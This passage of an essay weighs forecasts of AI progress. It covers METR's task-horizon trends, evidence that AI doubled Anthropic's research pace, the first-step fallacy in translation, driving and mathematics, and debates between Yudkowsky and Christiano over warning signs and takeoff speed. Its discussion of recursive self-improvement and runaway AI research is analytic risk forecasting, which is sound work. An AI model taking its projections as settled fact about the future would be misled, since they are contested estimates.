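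Growth like this can't last long. Three years of eightfold annual growth would turn $50 billion into more than $25 trillion, most of the output of the United States. But the forecasts depend on only two or three more years of growth, and they don't require revenue to grow eightfold each year. Aschenbrenner's trend requires computing power to grow about threefold a year.

Part of the recent speed may have come from a gain that developers can make only once. *METR Time Horizons*, a forum post written after METR's January update, predicted that the pace would slow in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning made up a sizable part of spending on computation. If reinforcement learning takes 1% of a training budget, a developer can do ten times as much of it and pay only 9% more. If it takes half, the same increase makes the whole budget 5.5 times as large. The slowdown had not appeared in METR's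 figures by November 2026, but the prediction extends through 2027.

### Tasks with checkable answers

Most of the evidence for faster progress comes from programming and mathematics. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) fitted eight kinds of curve to four measures of capability and checked how well each curve predicted later results. Progress sped up on three of the measures: METR's time horizon, an index of mathematics tests, and Epoch AI's own index, which combines many benchmarks. Reasoning models improved two to three times as fast as earlier kinds of model. A straight line best fitted the fourth measure, a set of unusual machine-learning problems that allows the model only five attempts and no outside tools.

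Progress may be slower on work that needs judgement, where a computer can't score the answers, and METR's November report has some evidence of this. METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff found none of the results useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Epoch AI gave six models tasks from its own daily work, and Hong (2026) reported in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none met the standard Epoch sets for employees.

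In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) tried to measure the gap with data that OpenAI and Google published about their own use of AI. At an 80% success rate, the horizons expected from METR's chart were 33 times as long as those OpenAI saw in its own work and 41 times as long as those Google saw.

How much this damages the argument depends on whether the gap is growing. If real work lags behind the benchmark but improves at the same rate, the factor of 33 amounts to about five doublings, which take 18 months at the current pace. The forecast would then be early by that much but otherwise right. Naam says the gap is widening, because OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than the extrapolations implied. Four months is short for a trend, and the internal figures probably depend on which jobs staff choose to hand over. But if the gap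 keeps widening, the trend in METR's chart is a poor guide to the work that *AI 2027* is about.

### AI's part in AI research

Until 2026, evidence on whether AI was speeding up AI research came largely from asking the researchers. In a May 2026 review of an Anthropic risk report, METR warned that a staff survey like the company's gave outsiders little information, because the sample was small and people are bad at judging how much AI helps them.

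An experiment avoids that problem. In METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), Michal Bravansky and Khalid Mahamud randomly assigned participants to use either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Claude Fable 5, and gave them eight working hours to make a training program run faster. People with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to get as far as the others did in eight, a 1.8-fold speed-up. This is the gain over an earlier model, so the gain over working without AI could be larger. The experiment was a pilot with one clearly scored task.

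The most detailed evidence comes from Anthropic, where METR staff spent eleven weeks between August and October 2026, interviewing about fifteen employees and studying internal data. Their central estimate was that the company was improving its models on well-defined tasks 1.9 times as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8 (Bot Mutiny, *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast*, 2026). Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, adds that the figure ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on the method, and drops to 1.4 when models from other developers are included. METR was confident that faster growth in computing power did not explain the speedup, and tentatively attributed about 80% of it to AI.

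If algorithms supply half of all progress, a doubling of the overall pace means algorithms are improving about three times as fast as before. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, a commentary on the findings, Mowshowitz (2026) thinks this is several months ahead of the timeline in *AI 2027*. (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds its own successors.) He also notes that METR's own team had not expected to find a substantial acceleration, which makes it less likely that their expectations biased the result.

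Outsiders can't check most of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* says that Anthropic removed most of the evidence the evaluators had found most informative, saying it could help competitors. Anthropic's public report in August had been more cautious, saying that AI was speeding up its research but not yet by a factor of 2. Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026) says that the private version of that report gave a central estimate just below 2 and acknowledged that the true figure might be above 2. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's indicators. The difference matters because companies tie safety measures to such thresholds. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that the company's July models had already crossed its early warning line.

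In Naam's comparison, Google's internal work fell even further short of METR's chart than OpenAI's did, which suggests a more modest role for AI. But Benjamin Todd, whom Mowshowitz quotes, extrapolated Anthropic's own data on AI research and found that the company's model Claude would be leading that research by mid-2027, with nearly full automation plausible by the end of that year.

Both accounts may be accurate, because Google's figures measure how long a task AI can complete reliably, while Anthropic's measure how far AI has automated research. Anthropic may also have handed more of its research to AI. METR's lower figure of 1.4 for all developers together would fit that explanation, though METR suggested other explanations, such as that Anthropic's earlier scores were too low.

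The remaining factor is the bottleneck, the share s that AI cannot speed up. Suppose coding takes half of researchers' time, and every project needs code and other work in fixed proportions. If AI made coding instantaneous, researchers could spend all their time on the other work and finish twice as many projects, so they would write at most twice as much code. Kwa, one of the METR researchers behind the time horizon, used similar reasoning to interpret Anthropic's rising code output. If output more than doubled, that would mean either that extra code can partly replace other work, as when a team tests ten ideas because it can't tell which one is good, or that much of the new code is worth very little. Output figures alone can't distinguish between these explanations.

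Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, distinguishes full automation of AI research from runaway progress, which the debate often conflates. AI may soon be able to do all of AI research without causing runaway progress. Progress would run away only if better AI added enough research labour, and that labour produced enough further improvement, to make each round faster than the last on the same number of chips. Davidson takes the doubling at Anthropic as strong evidence that full automation is closer than he had thought, and as moderate evidence for runaway progress. The doubling rules out the view that a shortage of computing power for experiments would stop any speed-up from extra labour. But the shortage could still limit progress later, and some better algorithms may be discoverable only in larger training runs. METR saw no obvious bottleneck for the coming year, but Anthropic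 redacted METR's analysis of the possible ones.

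## The case that early successes mislead

Anyone who extrapolates from past gains in AI assumes that the same kind of work will produce the next ones. Sceptics call this assumption the first-step fallacy when it is made without an argument. A person who commits it sees a machine do part of a task, or all of it badly, and infers that more of the same work will enable the machine to do the whole task well.

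The term comes from Yehoshua Bar-Hillel, an Israeli philosopher and linguist who worked on early machine translation. According to Forbes' *Lessons Learned From Computer Conversations And Taming AI 70 Years Ago* (2023), he thought the step from not doing something to doing it badly is usually much shorter than the step from doing it badly to doing it correctly. In a 1967 talk, he gave the example of a chess program that plays the first six or seven moves well, which doesn't imply that it will play the rest of the game well.

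Bar-Hillel then conceded that he might have picked a bad example. The day before, Seymour Papert of MIT had told the same conference that Richard Greenblatt's chess program played like a talented person with two years' experience. So Bar-Hillel went to MIT to play it. The program replied in a second or so each time, with the moves chess books recommend, until on the tenth move he deliberately played something no expert would advise. It ran for a minute and a half and then made a terrible mistake. Its good opening moves had evidently come from the books, so they didn't show how well the program could choose a move without them.

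The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus made the argument famous in *What Computers Can't Do* (1972). He wrote that AI research kept producing "early, dramatic success followed by sudden unexpected difficulties", and that its admirers made matters worse by exaggerating. In 1958 the developers of one chess program described it as good in the opening. A year later the mathematician Norbert Wiener told philosophers that chess machines could match a master's moves into the middle game. In October 1960 a ten-year-old novice beat the program in 35 moves.

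Dreyfus returned to the subject in 2012 with a comparison from his brother Stuart, an engineer. Stuart Dreyfus said that calling each improvement in a program progress towards real intelligence was like claiming that the first monkey to climb a tree was on its way to the moon. Climbing brings the monkey steadily closer to the moon, but only as far as the top of the tree, and it doesn't teach the monkey how to build a rocket.

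In *Why AI is Harder Than We Think* (2021), Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, applied Dreyfus's comparison to modern AI. She pointed out that people had hailed IBM's chess computer Deep Blue, its quiz program Watson and OpenAI's GPT-3 each as a step towards general intelligence. Those who did so assumed that skill at one task lies on a continuum with general intelligence.

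### Machine translation and the perceptron

In January 1954 IBM and Georgetown University showed the press a computer that translated Russian sentences into English using a vocabulary of 250 words and six rules of grammar (Hutchins, 2004, *The Georgetown-IBM experiment demonstrated in January 1954*). Plumb (1954) reported in The New York Times that IBM would design a machine specifically for translation and that it should be ready within three to five years.

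Nearly five years later, Bar-Hillel visited almost every major American group in the field. The researchers had quickly solved a large number of problems, which had persuaded many of them that a working system was close. But Bar-Hillel (1960) wrote in *The Present Status of Automatic Translation of Languages* that these problems were "just the simplest ones" and that the few that remained were very hard.

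This point about sampling applies well beyond translation. Suppose a team solves 80 of a project's 100 problems in two years. At that rate the other 20 would take six months, but if each takes ten times as much work as an earlier one, they will take five years.

A half-finished machine translator may also be worse than none. Bar-Hillel (1962), in *The Future of Machine Translation*, imagined a hundred scientists who want to read the same page. Each needs six minutes to read a good human translation and twelve to read the machine's, an assumption that was generous to the machine at the time. Using the machine saves a translator two hours of work but adds ten hours to the scientists' combined reading time.

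According to Dreyfus, five US agencies spent about $20 million on machine translation research in ten years. In 1966 a committee reporting to the government found "no immediate or predictable prospect of useful machine translation".

So far the episode supports Bar-Hillel completely. But he had also claimed that fully automatic, high-quality translation would never be possible, and he tried to prove it in *A Demonstration of the Nonfeasibility of Fully Automatic High Quality Translation* (Bar-Hillel, 1960). His example was the sentence "The box is in the pen". Macklovitch (1995) explains that a translator can't work out which kind of pen this is from grammar and a dictionary alone. The translator also needs knowledge of the world, in this case that boxes fit into a child's playpen and not into a writing pen. Bar-Hillel thought that computers could never have such knowledge, and he dismissed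 translation programs that learn as premature at best.

Machine translation eventually succeeded with programs that learn. By 2021 Mitchell listed translation between hundreds of languages among the things that had turned out to be relatively easy for machines, and today's language models have no trouble with the sentence about the box and the pen. The optimists of 1954 were wrong about the method, and about the date by roughly sixty years. Bar-Hillel saw both mistakes, but he wrongly believed that the goal could not be reached.

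The perceptron had a similar history. In 1958 the US Navy demonstrated this simple learning machine, and The New York Times reported that the Navy expected it to walk, talk, see, write, reproduce itself and be conscious of its existence. A perceptron multiplies each input by a weight, adds up the results, and answers "yes" if the total exceeds a threshold. In 1969 Papert and his MIT colleague Marvin Minsky showed how little a machine of this kind can do. It can't even learn to answer "yes" when exactly one of two inputs is on. For that, with weights a and b and threshold t, it would need

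a > t, b > t, a + b ≤ t and t ≥ 0

The first two conditions imply that a + b > 2t ≥ t, which contradicts the third. Interest and funding fell sharply in the following years.

The obstacle was real, but adding a second layer of such units overcomes it. Deep learning, the method behind nearly all current AI, uses many layers, and Mitchell calls the perceptron a "rudimentary precursor" of it. The Navy was therefore looking at a true precursor about half a century early, and for most of that time nobody could have told it from a false one.

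### Driving

The modern history of driverless cars begins with races that DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, held to encourage the technology. In the first, in 2004, no vehicle got further than about seven miles. The next year, five vehicles finished a desert course of 132 miles. In November 2007, six completed a course through a mock town, in traffic with other robots and cars driven by people. Leading members of the winning teams later joined Google, which in 2009 began the project that became Waymo.

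Mitchell collected several of the promises that followed. The Guardian predicted in a 2015 headline that readers would be permanent backseat drivers from 2020, various carmakers set the same target year, and Elon Musk said in 2019 that Tesla would have over a million fully self-driving cars on the road a year later. Mitchell found that none of these promises had come true. Waymo opened a driverless service to the public in October 2020, but only in part of the Phoenix area. Its whole fleet was 4,488 vehicles in November 2026, according to Rivers (2026), in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*.

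The 2007 race had left out much of what makes city driving difficult. DARPA's rules did not require the vehicles to deal with pedestrians or read traffic lights. Like Greenblatt's chess program, which succeeded in the opening, the cars had succeeded in the predictable part of the task.

Unexpected situations were still the problem for self-driving cars in 2026. Several Waymo cars drove into a closed construction zone on a California freeway, and one tried to get around highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. California barred Waymo from its freeways on 11 November, although the company said that nobody had been hurt and nothing hit. Waymo then stopped using freeways nationwide. It had used them in only five of its 13 areas (Aguilar Prieto, 2026, *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*). It then issued one recall because its cars had entered closed lanes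 (Chen, 2026, *Waymo recalls robotaxis after they drove into closed freeway lanes*) and another because they did not stay stopped for police hand signals. Waymo had already recalled nearly 3,800 vehicles in June (Slashdot, 2026, *Waymo Robotaxis Pulled From Freeways Indefinitely*).

Bergstrom and West predict this sort of trouble in *The First-Step Fallacy*, a lesson from an online course on language models. They argue that AI systems often fail when rare events occur because those events are missing from the training data. They quote the writer Ted Chiang, who observed that a self-driving car trained on millions of miles can still hit an overturned truck, while a person in a first driving lesson knows to stop.

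But the cars' overall record is good. *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans...* (Fortune, 2026) reported that the company gives more than half a million rides a week. By Waymo's own analysis, its cars had 82% fewer injury crashes across 270 million driverless miles than comparable human drivers. A system can be bad at unusual situations and still be safer than people on average, because most driving is routine. That weakness has still limited where the cars may go and how fast the service can grow.

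The races did turn out to be a first step toward driverless cars, but people who expected the cars because of them were badly wrong about how long the remaining steps would take.

### Mathematics

Mathematics used to be one of the sceptics' best examples. In 1957 the AI pioneer Herbert Simon predicted that within ten years a computer would discover and prove an important new theorem. He had some grounds for this, since that year the Logic Theorist, a program he had written with two colleagues, proved 38 of 52 theorems from a standard work on logic. Dreyfus went looking for the important theorem and found only an excited review of a program's proof that two angles of an isosceles triangle are equal. The review said that the greatest mathematicians had missed this proof for 2,000 years, but Pappus of Alexandria had published it around AD 300.

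Something similar happened in October 2025, when an OpenAI executive announced that GPT-5 had solved ten open problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. The model had actually found solutions already published.

By then, the International Mathematical Olympiad of July 2025 had provided better evidence. Models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind each solved five of the six problems, earning gold-medal scores that most forecasters had thought unlikely so soon. Sceptics weren't much impressed. Bergstrom and West had used "LLMs [large language models] can't do math yet, but they will only get better" as an example of first-step thinking. Two months after the gold medals, EDUCAUSE Review's *An AI Plateau?* (2025) suggested that language models were perhaps close to their limits and might not be enough for reasoning.

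The skeptics had a reasonable argument. A gifted teenager can solve an olympiad problem in an hour or two, and the examiners know in advance that it has a solution. In research, nobody may know whether a proof exists, and the search for one can take decades.

In October 2026 OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, with solutions to or progress on 372 problems. The next day it withdrew three of them because of a sign error (*OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts...*, Retraction Watch, 2026). On 20 November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers and perhaps the most famous open problem in mathematics. He found it with the company's model Claude (*An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, Understanding AI, 2026).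 Alpöge guided the approach, but by his account Claude was far ahead of him near the end. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step, and the Lean community certified it the day after its release.

Sixteen months had passed since the olympiad. Anyone who had called the gold medals a first step towards the Riemann hypothesis would have sounded like the people Dreyfus mocked.

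### What separates the two cases

Much of the difference comes from how many times a system may fail. If an attempt at a proof has a chance p of succeeding, and attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of n attempts succeeds is

1 − (1 − p)^n

A success rate of one in a thousand is enough for a mathematician, because the chance of at least one success in 5,000 independent attempts is more than 99%. The failures use only computing time, provided that something can pick out the success, as Lean can for formal proofs. But if a taxi company's self-driving cars failed on one ride in a thousand, half a million rides a week would produce 500 failures a week on public roads, and the company would have to close.

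The real figures show the same contrast. Mowshowitz noted in *New Math from OpenAI* (2026) that OpenAI's model had received about 4,000 problems, mostly with a single prompt each. It made progress on about 9% of them, and people rightly treated this as a triumph. OpenAI lost three manuscripts and suffered some embarrassment because of the model's sign error. Waymo, by contrast, lost the use of freeways over mistakes that injured nobody.

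The physical world also limits how much a system can practice. A model can attempt the same hard theorem thousands of times in a day. If a certain kind of police roadblock turned up once in 100 million miles (an invented rate), Waymo's cars would have met it about three times in their 270 million miles. Simulation helps, but only with situations that somebody has thought to include.

Checkable answers were not enough by themselves. Computers could already check proofs in 1957, but Simon's forecast still failed. Minsky explained why in 1961. Trial and error works on simple problems, but on harder ones the number of possible steps grows enormously, so p in the formula becomes tiny. If p is one in a trillion, 5,000 attempts raise the chance of success to only five in a billion. Learning from huge amounts of data made p large enough for repeated attempts to succeed. How misleading an early success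 looks also depends a good deal on which success one counts as the first. If one starts from the Logic Theorist instead of the olympiad, the path to the Riemann hypothesis took 69 years, far longer than the path from the desert race to a taxi service.

Bar-Hillel stated the difference in advance, at least in part, in 1962, when he remarked that everyone knows what a correct computation is but nobody has a serious criterion for a good translation. In 1988 the roboticist Hans Moravec wrote that it is comparatively easy to make computers do well on intelligence tests and very hard to give them the perception and movement of a one-year-old. Mitchell drew on both Moravec and Minsky in 2021, when she listed complex mathematical problems as easier for machines and walking down a crowded pavement as hard.

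Her hard list also included holding a conversation, and ChatGPT came out the following year. The possible criteria sort the cases like this:

| Task | Can a computer check the result? | Cost of a typical error | Physical world? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | Yes, if the proof is formal | Some computing time | No |
| Translation | No | Usually small | No |
| Conversation | No | Usually small | No |
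| Driving | Only in part | Up to a death | Yes |

If checkability alone explained the outcomes, translation and conversation should have turned out like driving. The seriousness of errors fits all four rows. Bar-Hillel himself accepted that a rough translation is good enough for many purposes, and his insistence on expert quality made the goal look so distant. But these are four cases, sorted after their outcomes were known, and the two columns on the right vary together, so we can't tell from them which matters more. Nobody could have used any of the columns in July 2025 to tell that the Riemann hypothesis was 16 months away instead of 16 years.

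### Which version of the argument survives

Sceptics have used the first-step fallacy to support two different conclusions. One is that an approach will never reach its goal, just as a monkey climbing a tree will never reach the moon. Predictions of this kind, such as Bar-Hillel's proof about translation, have done badly. *The Artificial Intelligence of Hubert L. Dreyfus* (Papert, 1968) attributes another to Dreyfus, who is said to have argued that a computer could not move a mechanical arm fast enough for ping-pong. In 2024 a robot arm from Google DeepMind beat every beginner it played at table tennis and about half of the intermediate players. The monkey comparison works only because we already know that trees don't reach the moon, and nobody in 1958 had that sort of knowledge about perceptrons.

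Bar-Hillel drew a more modest conclusion. People solve the easy problems first, so early progress is a biased sample, and anyone who extrapolates from it needs a separate reason to think the remaining problems are of the same kind. This argument has held up well, especially for tasks where a system must get nearly everything right before anyone can use it. It is much weaker for tasks where one success in a thousand attempts is enough and a computer can identify which attempt succeeded.

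Trend forecasters can reply that they rely on many measured steps, not one. That improves on Simon, but the bias remains if the measured tasks are the easy kind. The tasks behind METR's time horizons are scored automatically, which puts them with mathematics among the easy kind. AI research includes both kinds. A model can try a thousand ways to make a program faster and keep the best, but a laboratory can't run a thousand of its largest training experiments to find out which were worthwhile. Bar-Hillel's argument gives some reason to expect that AI will master the second kind of work later than the first, but not that it never will.

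People who have to prepare for a technology need to distinguish between one that is late and one that will never arrive. In 2020, after all the promised dates for driverless cars had passed, a transport regulator could easily have concluded that the cars were hype and moved staff to other work. Six years later, California had to decide what to do about driverless cars that drive around police roadblocks.

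## The case that no agreed warning will come in time

A regulator who can't tell a late technology from a failed one may decide to wait for a clearer sign. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argued in *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence* (2017) that people who wait for a clear sign of AGI will wait too long. He thought informed people would still disagree about AGI however near it came, and most of them would treat the disagreement as a reason to do nothing yet. He didn't claim to know that AGI was near.

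### Smoke without an alarm

Yudkowsky starts from an experiment that the psychologists Bibb Latané and John Darley published in 1968. Students filled in a questionnaire while smoke slowly filled the room. Students on their own reacted 75% of the time. If three students sitting together had each decided independently, at least one should have reacted in

1 − 0.25³ ≈ 98%

of groups. Only three groups out of eight did, although the smoke became thick enough to make people cough. When a student sat with two actors who pretended not to care, the rate fell to 10%.

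Yudkowsky thinks that each student was afraid of looking panicky, glanced at the others, and saw them trying to look calm too. A fire alarm solves this problem even though it is weaker evidence of fire than smoke coming under a door. Everyone hears it and knows that everyone else has heard it, so nobody looks foolish for leaving.

Yudkowsky expected many signs of progress toward AGI but none that people would agree was a warning, because they can always read a striking result as a discovery about the task. When IBM's Deep Blue beat the world chess champion in 1997, people mostly learned that a machine could play chess without any very general method. AlphaGo impressed Yudkowsky more because its methods were more general, but anyone could still say that Go had turned out to be easier than expected. To know whether a Go victory reliably comes ten years before AGI, we would have to observe the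 development of AI many times, and we can observe it only once.

He offers a way to check whether a person's hesitation is about the evidence. Someone might think there is a 50% chance of AGI within some number of years and feel that this is too uncertain to act on. If they would act without hesitating once everyone else gave the same figure and agreed on what to do, their doubts were about other people's opinions rather than about AI.

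### The Wright brothers and Fermi

Yudkowsky claims that, historically, even the people who made a breakthrough often misjudged it shortly beforehand. Wilbur Wright told his brother in 1901 that powered flight was fifty years away, and they flew in 1903. In 1939 the physicist Enrico Fermi was 90% confident that uranium could not sustain a chain reaction, and in 1942 he ran the first one.

Both stories are true, but they are weaker evidence than they seem. Wilbur Wright told his in a 1908 speech. He had made the forecast after a bad season in which the brothers' glider produced far less lift than they had calculated. They then built a wind tunnel, tested some 200 wing shapes, and had a glider that flew well by the autumn of 1902. So the brothers had good evidence more than a year ahead that they would succeed, though hardly anyone else did.

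Fermi's 90% comes from the recollections of his colleague Leo Szilard. Fermi had called a chain reaction a remote possibility, and when the physicist Isidor Rabi asked what that meant, he said ten per cent. Rabi answered that ten per cent is not remote if we may die of it. A one-in-ten event that happens is no proof of bad judgement, and Szilard thought the chance was high enough to act on. In August 1939 Einstein signed a letter to President Roosevelt that Szilard had helped to write, more than three years before the reaction in the squash court. (Yudkowsky adds that in 1940 Fermi put nuclear power fifty years off, but admits that he has lost the source.)

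He also chose cases in which the technology came early. The researchers who promised machine translation within five years in 1954 were wrong in the other direction, as were the carmakers who promised driverless cars by 2020. Such cases don't refute him, because his conclusion is that an expert's feeling of distance tells us little either way. Suppose experts call a technology "decades away" 90% of the time when it really is, and 80% of the time when it is close (both figures invented). Someone who thinks there is a 20% chance that it is close, and then hears an expert say this, should lower the figure only to

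(0.2 × 0.8) / (0.2 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.9) ≈ 18%

Yudkowsky had some evidence that AI experts were in this position. At a conference where well-known researchers agreed that AGI was far off, he asked them to name the least impressive thing they were very confident nobody could do within two years. After a silence, one panellist suggested a robot that empties a dishwasher without breaking anything. Another suggested a score of 80 to 90% on Winograd schemas, which are sentences where a reader needs knowledge of the world to tell what a pronoun refers to. The second forecast seems to have been correct for the two years, but a language model scored above 90% in 2019.

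His explanation is that researchers judge how far off advanced AI is by how hard their work feels with today's tools. Those tools were improving very fast. According to the most common answer he got on Twitter, one graduate student could do in a week anything the whole field could have done with neural networks five years earlier. But people at the frontier always work on whatever is still hard, so their work never starts to feel easy.

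### Acting without an alarm

Katja Grace, the lead researcher at the forecasting group AI Impacts, doubts that people need an alarm. *Beyond fire alarms* (Grace, 2021) argues that even fire alarms don't work this way. In a filmed rerun of the smoke experiment with a fire alarm added, people surrounded by calm actors still stayed in their seats. In another film, people sat through an alarm, growing more nervous, until someone in an official-looking vest told them to leave. A 1979 fire at a Woolworths store killed ten people, all in the restaurant, where some customers had hoped to finish their meals.

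Grace thinks real fire alarms help mostly by alerting people who are asleep or haven't noticed the fire. They also give a cautious person something impersonal to point to, but many things short of an alarm can do the same. For example, someone who asks "have you seen GPT-3?" is citing a fact, and so sounds less nervous than someone who says that AI is scary. She agrees that fear of embarrassment makes people too slow to respond. But in her account, concern builds gradually as evidence accumulates and a few people risk looking silly first.

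Two of her cases show the strength and limits of this view. In the early 1970s, a few biologists began to worry about experiments that combined DNA from different species. Other scientists opposed the worried biologists until the end, yet by 1975 the field had met at Asilomar in California and agreed on restrictions. The people who judged the risk also ran the laboratories, so they responded quickly.

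The response to ozone depletion took much longer. Chemists warned in 1974 that the gases in spray cans could destroy the ozone layer, and Grace notes that several countries banned some uses after a 1976 report from the US National Academy of Sciences. But governments didn't agree on a worldwide treaty until 1987, two years after British scientists reported a hole over Antarctica. So people did act on partial evidence, as Grace says, but the treaty, the most important step, came after the hole. Her examples show that L, the response time, is finite without an alarm, but not that it is shorter than T, the time until the danger arrives.

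### Christiano's slightly worse system

Paul Christiano, a safety researcher then at OpenAI, gave a reason to expect signs that nobody could overlook. His 2018 essay *Takeoff speeds* argued that before anyone builds an incredibly intelligent AI, someone will probably build a slightly worse one, which would change the economy and military power almost as much. The most powerful systems would therefore arrive in a world already in upheaval. Christiano predicted that world output would double within some four-year period before it first doubled in a single year. Doubling in four years requires growth of about 19% a year, compared with about 3% recently.

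In September 2021 Yudkowsky and Christiano argued about the essay online. Yudkowsky accepted that something slightly worse usually comes first, but denied that its effects are only slightly smaller. For example, chimpanzees have nearly all of the human brain's design but far less than a tenth of the human impact on the world. The Wright brothers built prototypes before their Flyer, but those weren't aeroplanes that flew more slowly. An hour before Fermi's pile of uranium and graphite went critical, it was almost critical but produced no useful power.

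The pile shows how a threshold works. Suppose each neutron leads on average to k new ones. While k is below 1, a single neutron gives rise to a total of

1 + k + k² + … = 1 / (1 − k)

neutrons, which is 50 if k is 0.98 and 100 if k is 0.99. At 1.01 the sum has no limit, and the reaction doubles every 70 generations until something stops it. A change of 2% in k separates a pile that dies out from one that can run a power station.

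Yet Fermi was not surprised that day. His team measured neutrons as they added each layer. As k approaches 1, the total rises and its reciprocal, 1 − k, falls towards zero, so they could work out in advance which layer would bring the pile to the threshold. Most of the world did not have those measurements and learned of the threshold from the headlines about Hiroshima. A smooth approach to a sudden change therefore gives warning only to people who can see the right measurements.

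Christiano replied that developers work directly on making AI useful, whereas evolution never selected chimpanzees for usefulness, so AI's usefulness should rise more steadily. He also argued that big jumps happen in neglected fields. AlphaGo came when a large laboratory entered a contest that individual programmers had led, but nobody could make a similar jump in an industry where rivals have already spent trillions on the easy gains. Finally, he argued that if some AI could improve itself beyond control in a day, an earlier AI that needed a month would already have done so.

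He expected AI coding assistants to be poor at first, then slightly less poor, and to make programmers much faster before anything dramatic happened. He guessed that Codex, OpenAI's programming model, would bring in less than $10 million a year at first and that this figure would then double annually. Yudkowsky said he would have no right to be very surprised by either stagnation or a leap, which makes his view much harder to test.

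Coding assistants have since improved through many useful steps, as Christiano said they would, though the leading AI companies' revenue has grown much faster than the annual doubling he guessed for Codex. He also described a point at which AI doubles the pace of progress in the whole field. METR estimates that Anthropic had nearly doubled its own pace by autumn 2026, but that developers as a whole had not.

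Growth in world output has not changed in the same way. AI research may speed up a great deal before the economy does, in which case Christiano's economic sign would come late or not at all. Yudkowsky had argued for expecting this order by saying that scientists could already design a vaccine in a day, and that the rest of the time went on getting permission to sell it.

### The olympiad bet

In November 2021 Christiano and Yudkowsky found that they gave different probabilities to an AI being able to win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad in any year from 2022 to 2025. In *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer* (2022), Christiano recorded his probability as 8% and Yudkowsky's as at least 16%. Christiano gave only 4% to an AI solving the hardest problem.

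Models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached gold in July 2025, and Christiano confirmed that the answer was yes. Yudkowsky had given this twice the probability that Christiano had, so someone who had trusted both men equally should now favour Yudkowsky by two to one, if this bet is the only evidence. If no AI had won gold, that person should have favoured Christiano by only about 1.1 to one (0.92/0.84). Both men had poor Brier scores, where lower is better. Yudkowsky scored 0.71 and Christiano 0.85, while a forecast of 50% would have scored 0.25. Christiano's 4% forecast that an AI would solve the hardest problem did better, since both models failed on that problem, the sixth.

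Christiano had written beforehand that a gold medal would raise his probability of transformative AI by 2040 from 25% to about 40%, and of a very fast takeoff from 30% to about 50%. But he warned that the result would be weak evidence about whether progress is smooth in crowded fields, because few people had worked on automated proof and there was no trend to extrapolate.

Both sides could cite the result. A slightly worse system did come first. AlphaProof had solved four of the six problems in 2024, as Epoch AI's *What will the IMO tell us about AI math capabilities* pointed out before the 2025 contest. But AlphaProof was a specialised system that wrote formal proofs, while OpenAI's 2025 system was a language model that wrote its proofs in ordinary prose, with no tools and the same time limits as the students, according to the announcement quoted in Willison (2025), *OpenAI's gold medal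 performance on the International Math Olympiad*.

Epoch AI's *We didn't learn much from the IMO* (2025) then argued that the medals showed little about progress, because the five solved problems were no harder than ones AI could already solve and the sixth was much harder than any a system had solved. This was a careful reading of the evidence. Just over fifteen months later, an Anthropic mathematician and Claude proved the Riemann hypothesis. The episode is a strong example of what Yudkowsky meant by smoke that is always arguable.

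### How often technologies jump

Yudkowsky and Christiano both argued from a handful of historical examples. AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015), which the group kept extending until 2020, is a more systematic attempt to find out how often technology jumps. AI Impacts measured the size of a jump in years of progress at the earlier pace:

jump = (new value − last value) / earlier yearly progress − years elapsed

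Suppose a record stood at 600 units five years ago and had been rising by 2 units a year, and a new machine now reaches 800. At the earlier rate, that gain would have taken 100 years. It took 5, so the jump is 95 years. AI Impacts counted jumps of more than 10 years, called those of 100 years or more "large", and called a jump "robust" if it clearly broke with the earlier trend.

AI Impacts examined 38 trends in 21 areas of technology. It found 88 jumps of more than 10 years of progress, of which 39 were large, but only 14 of those were also robust. Those 14 came from ten events and occurred in 12 of the 38 trends, or 32%. The share for technology in general is probably lower, because AI Impacts looked for trends that seemed likely to contain jumps.

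*Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020) describes the ten events. One is nuclear weapons, a jump of about 7,000 years in explosive power for a given weight. Others are the first Egyptian pyramid, two transatlantic telegraph cables and the *Great Eastern*, an 1850s steamship about five times as heavy as any before it. The ship's jump is around 400 years if one expects size to grow exponentially, but only 11 to 13 years on a steeper curve that fits the earlier ships better. The size of a jump can therefore depend on which curve the analyst chose.

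Aeroplanes had been getting faster since 1903, but none flew the roughly 1,600 miles across the Atlantic non-stop until 1919. That first flight was about four times as fast as the best liner, so 16 years of gradual improvement appeared in the record for Atlantic crossings all at once. Grace thinks someone tracking the speed of rockets could have predicted the similar jump that came in 1957, when the first intercontinental missile flew. This partly reconciles Yudkowsky with Christiano, because a change can have abrupt effects and still be gradual in a measurement that few people watch.

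Two of the trends concern AI. Between 1984 and 2018, the ratings of the best chess programs never jumped by more than 10 years' worth of progress at once. AlexNet, the image-recognition network that set off the deep learning boom in 2012, did not stand out from the previous two years of competition results, so someone watching only for jumps would have missed it.

### Mapping the milestones

In *Artificial Canaries*, Cremer and Whittlestone proposed using maps of AI milestones to choose which warning signs to watch for before any appear. On a map with arrows from each milestone to whatever it makes possible, the canaries are the milestones that many later steps depend on.

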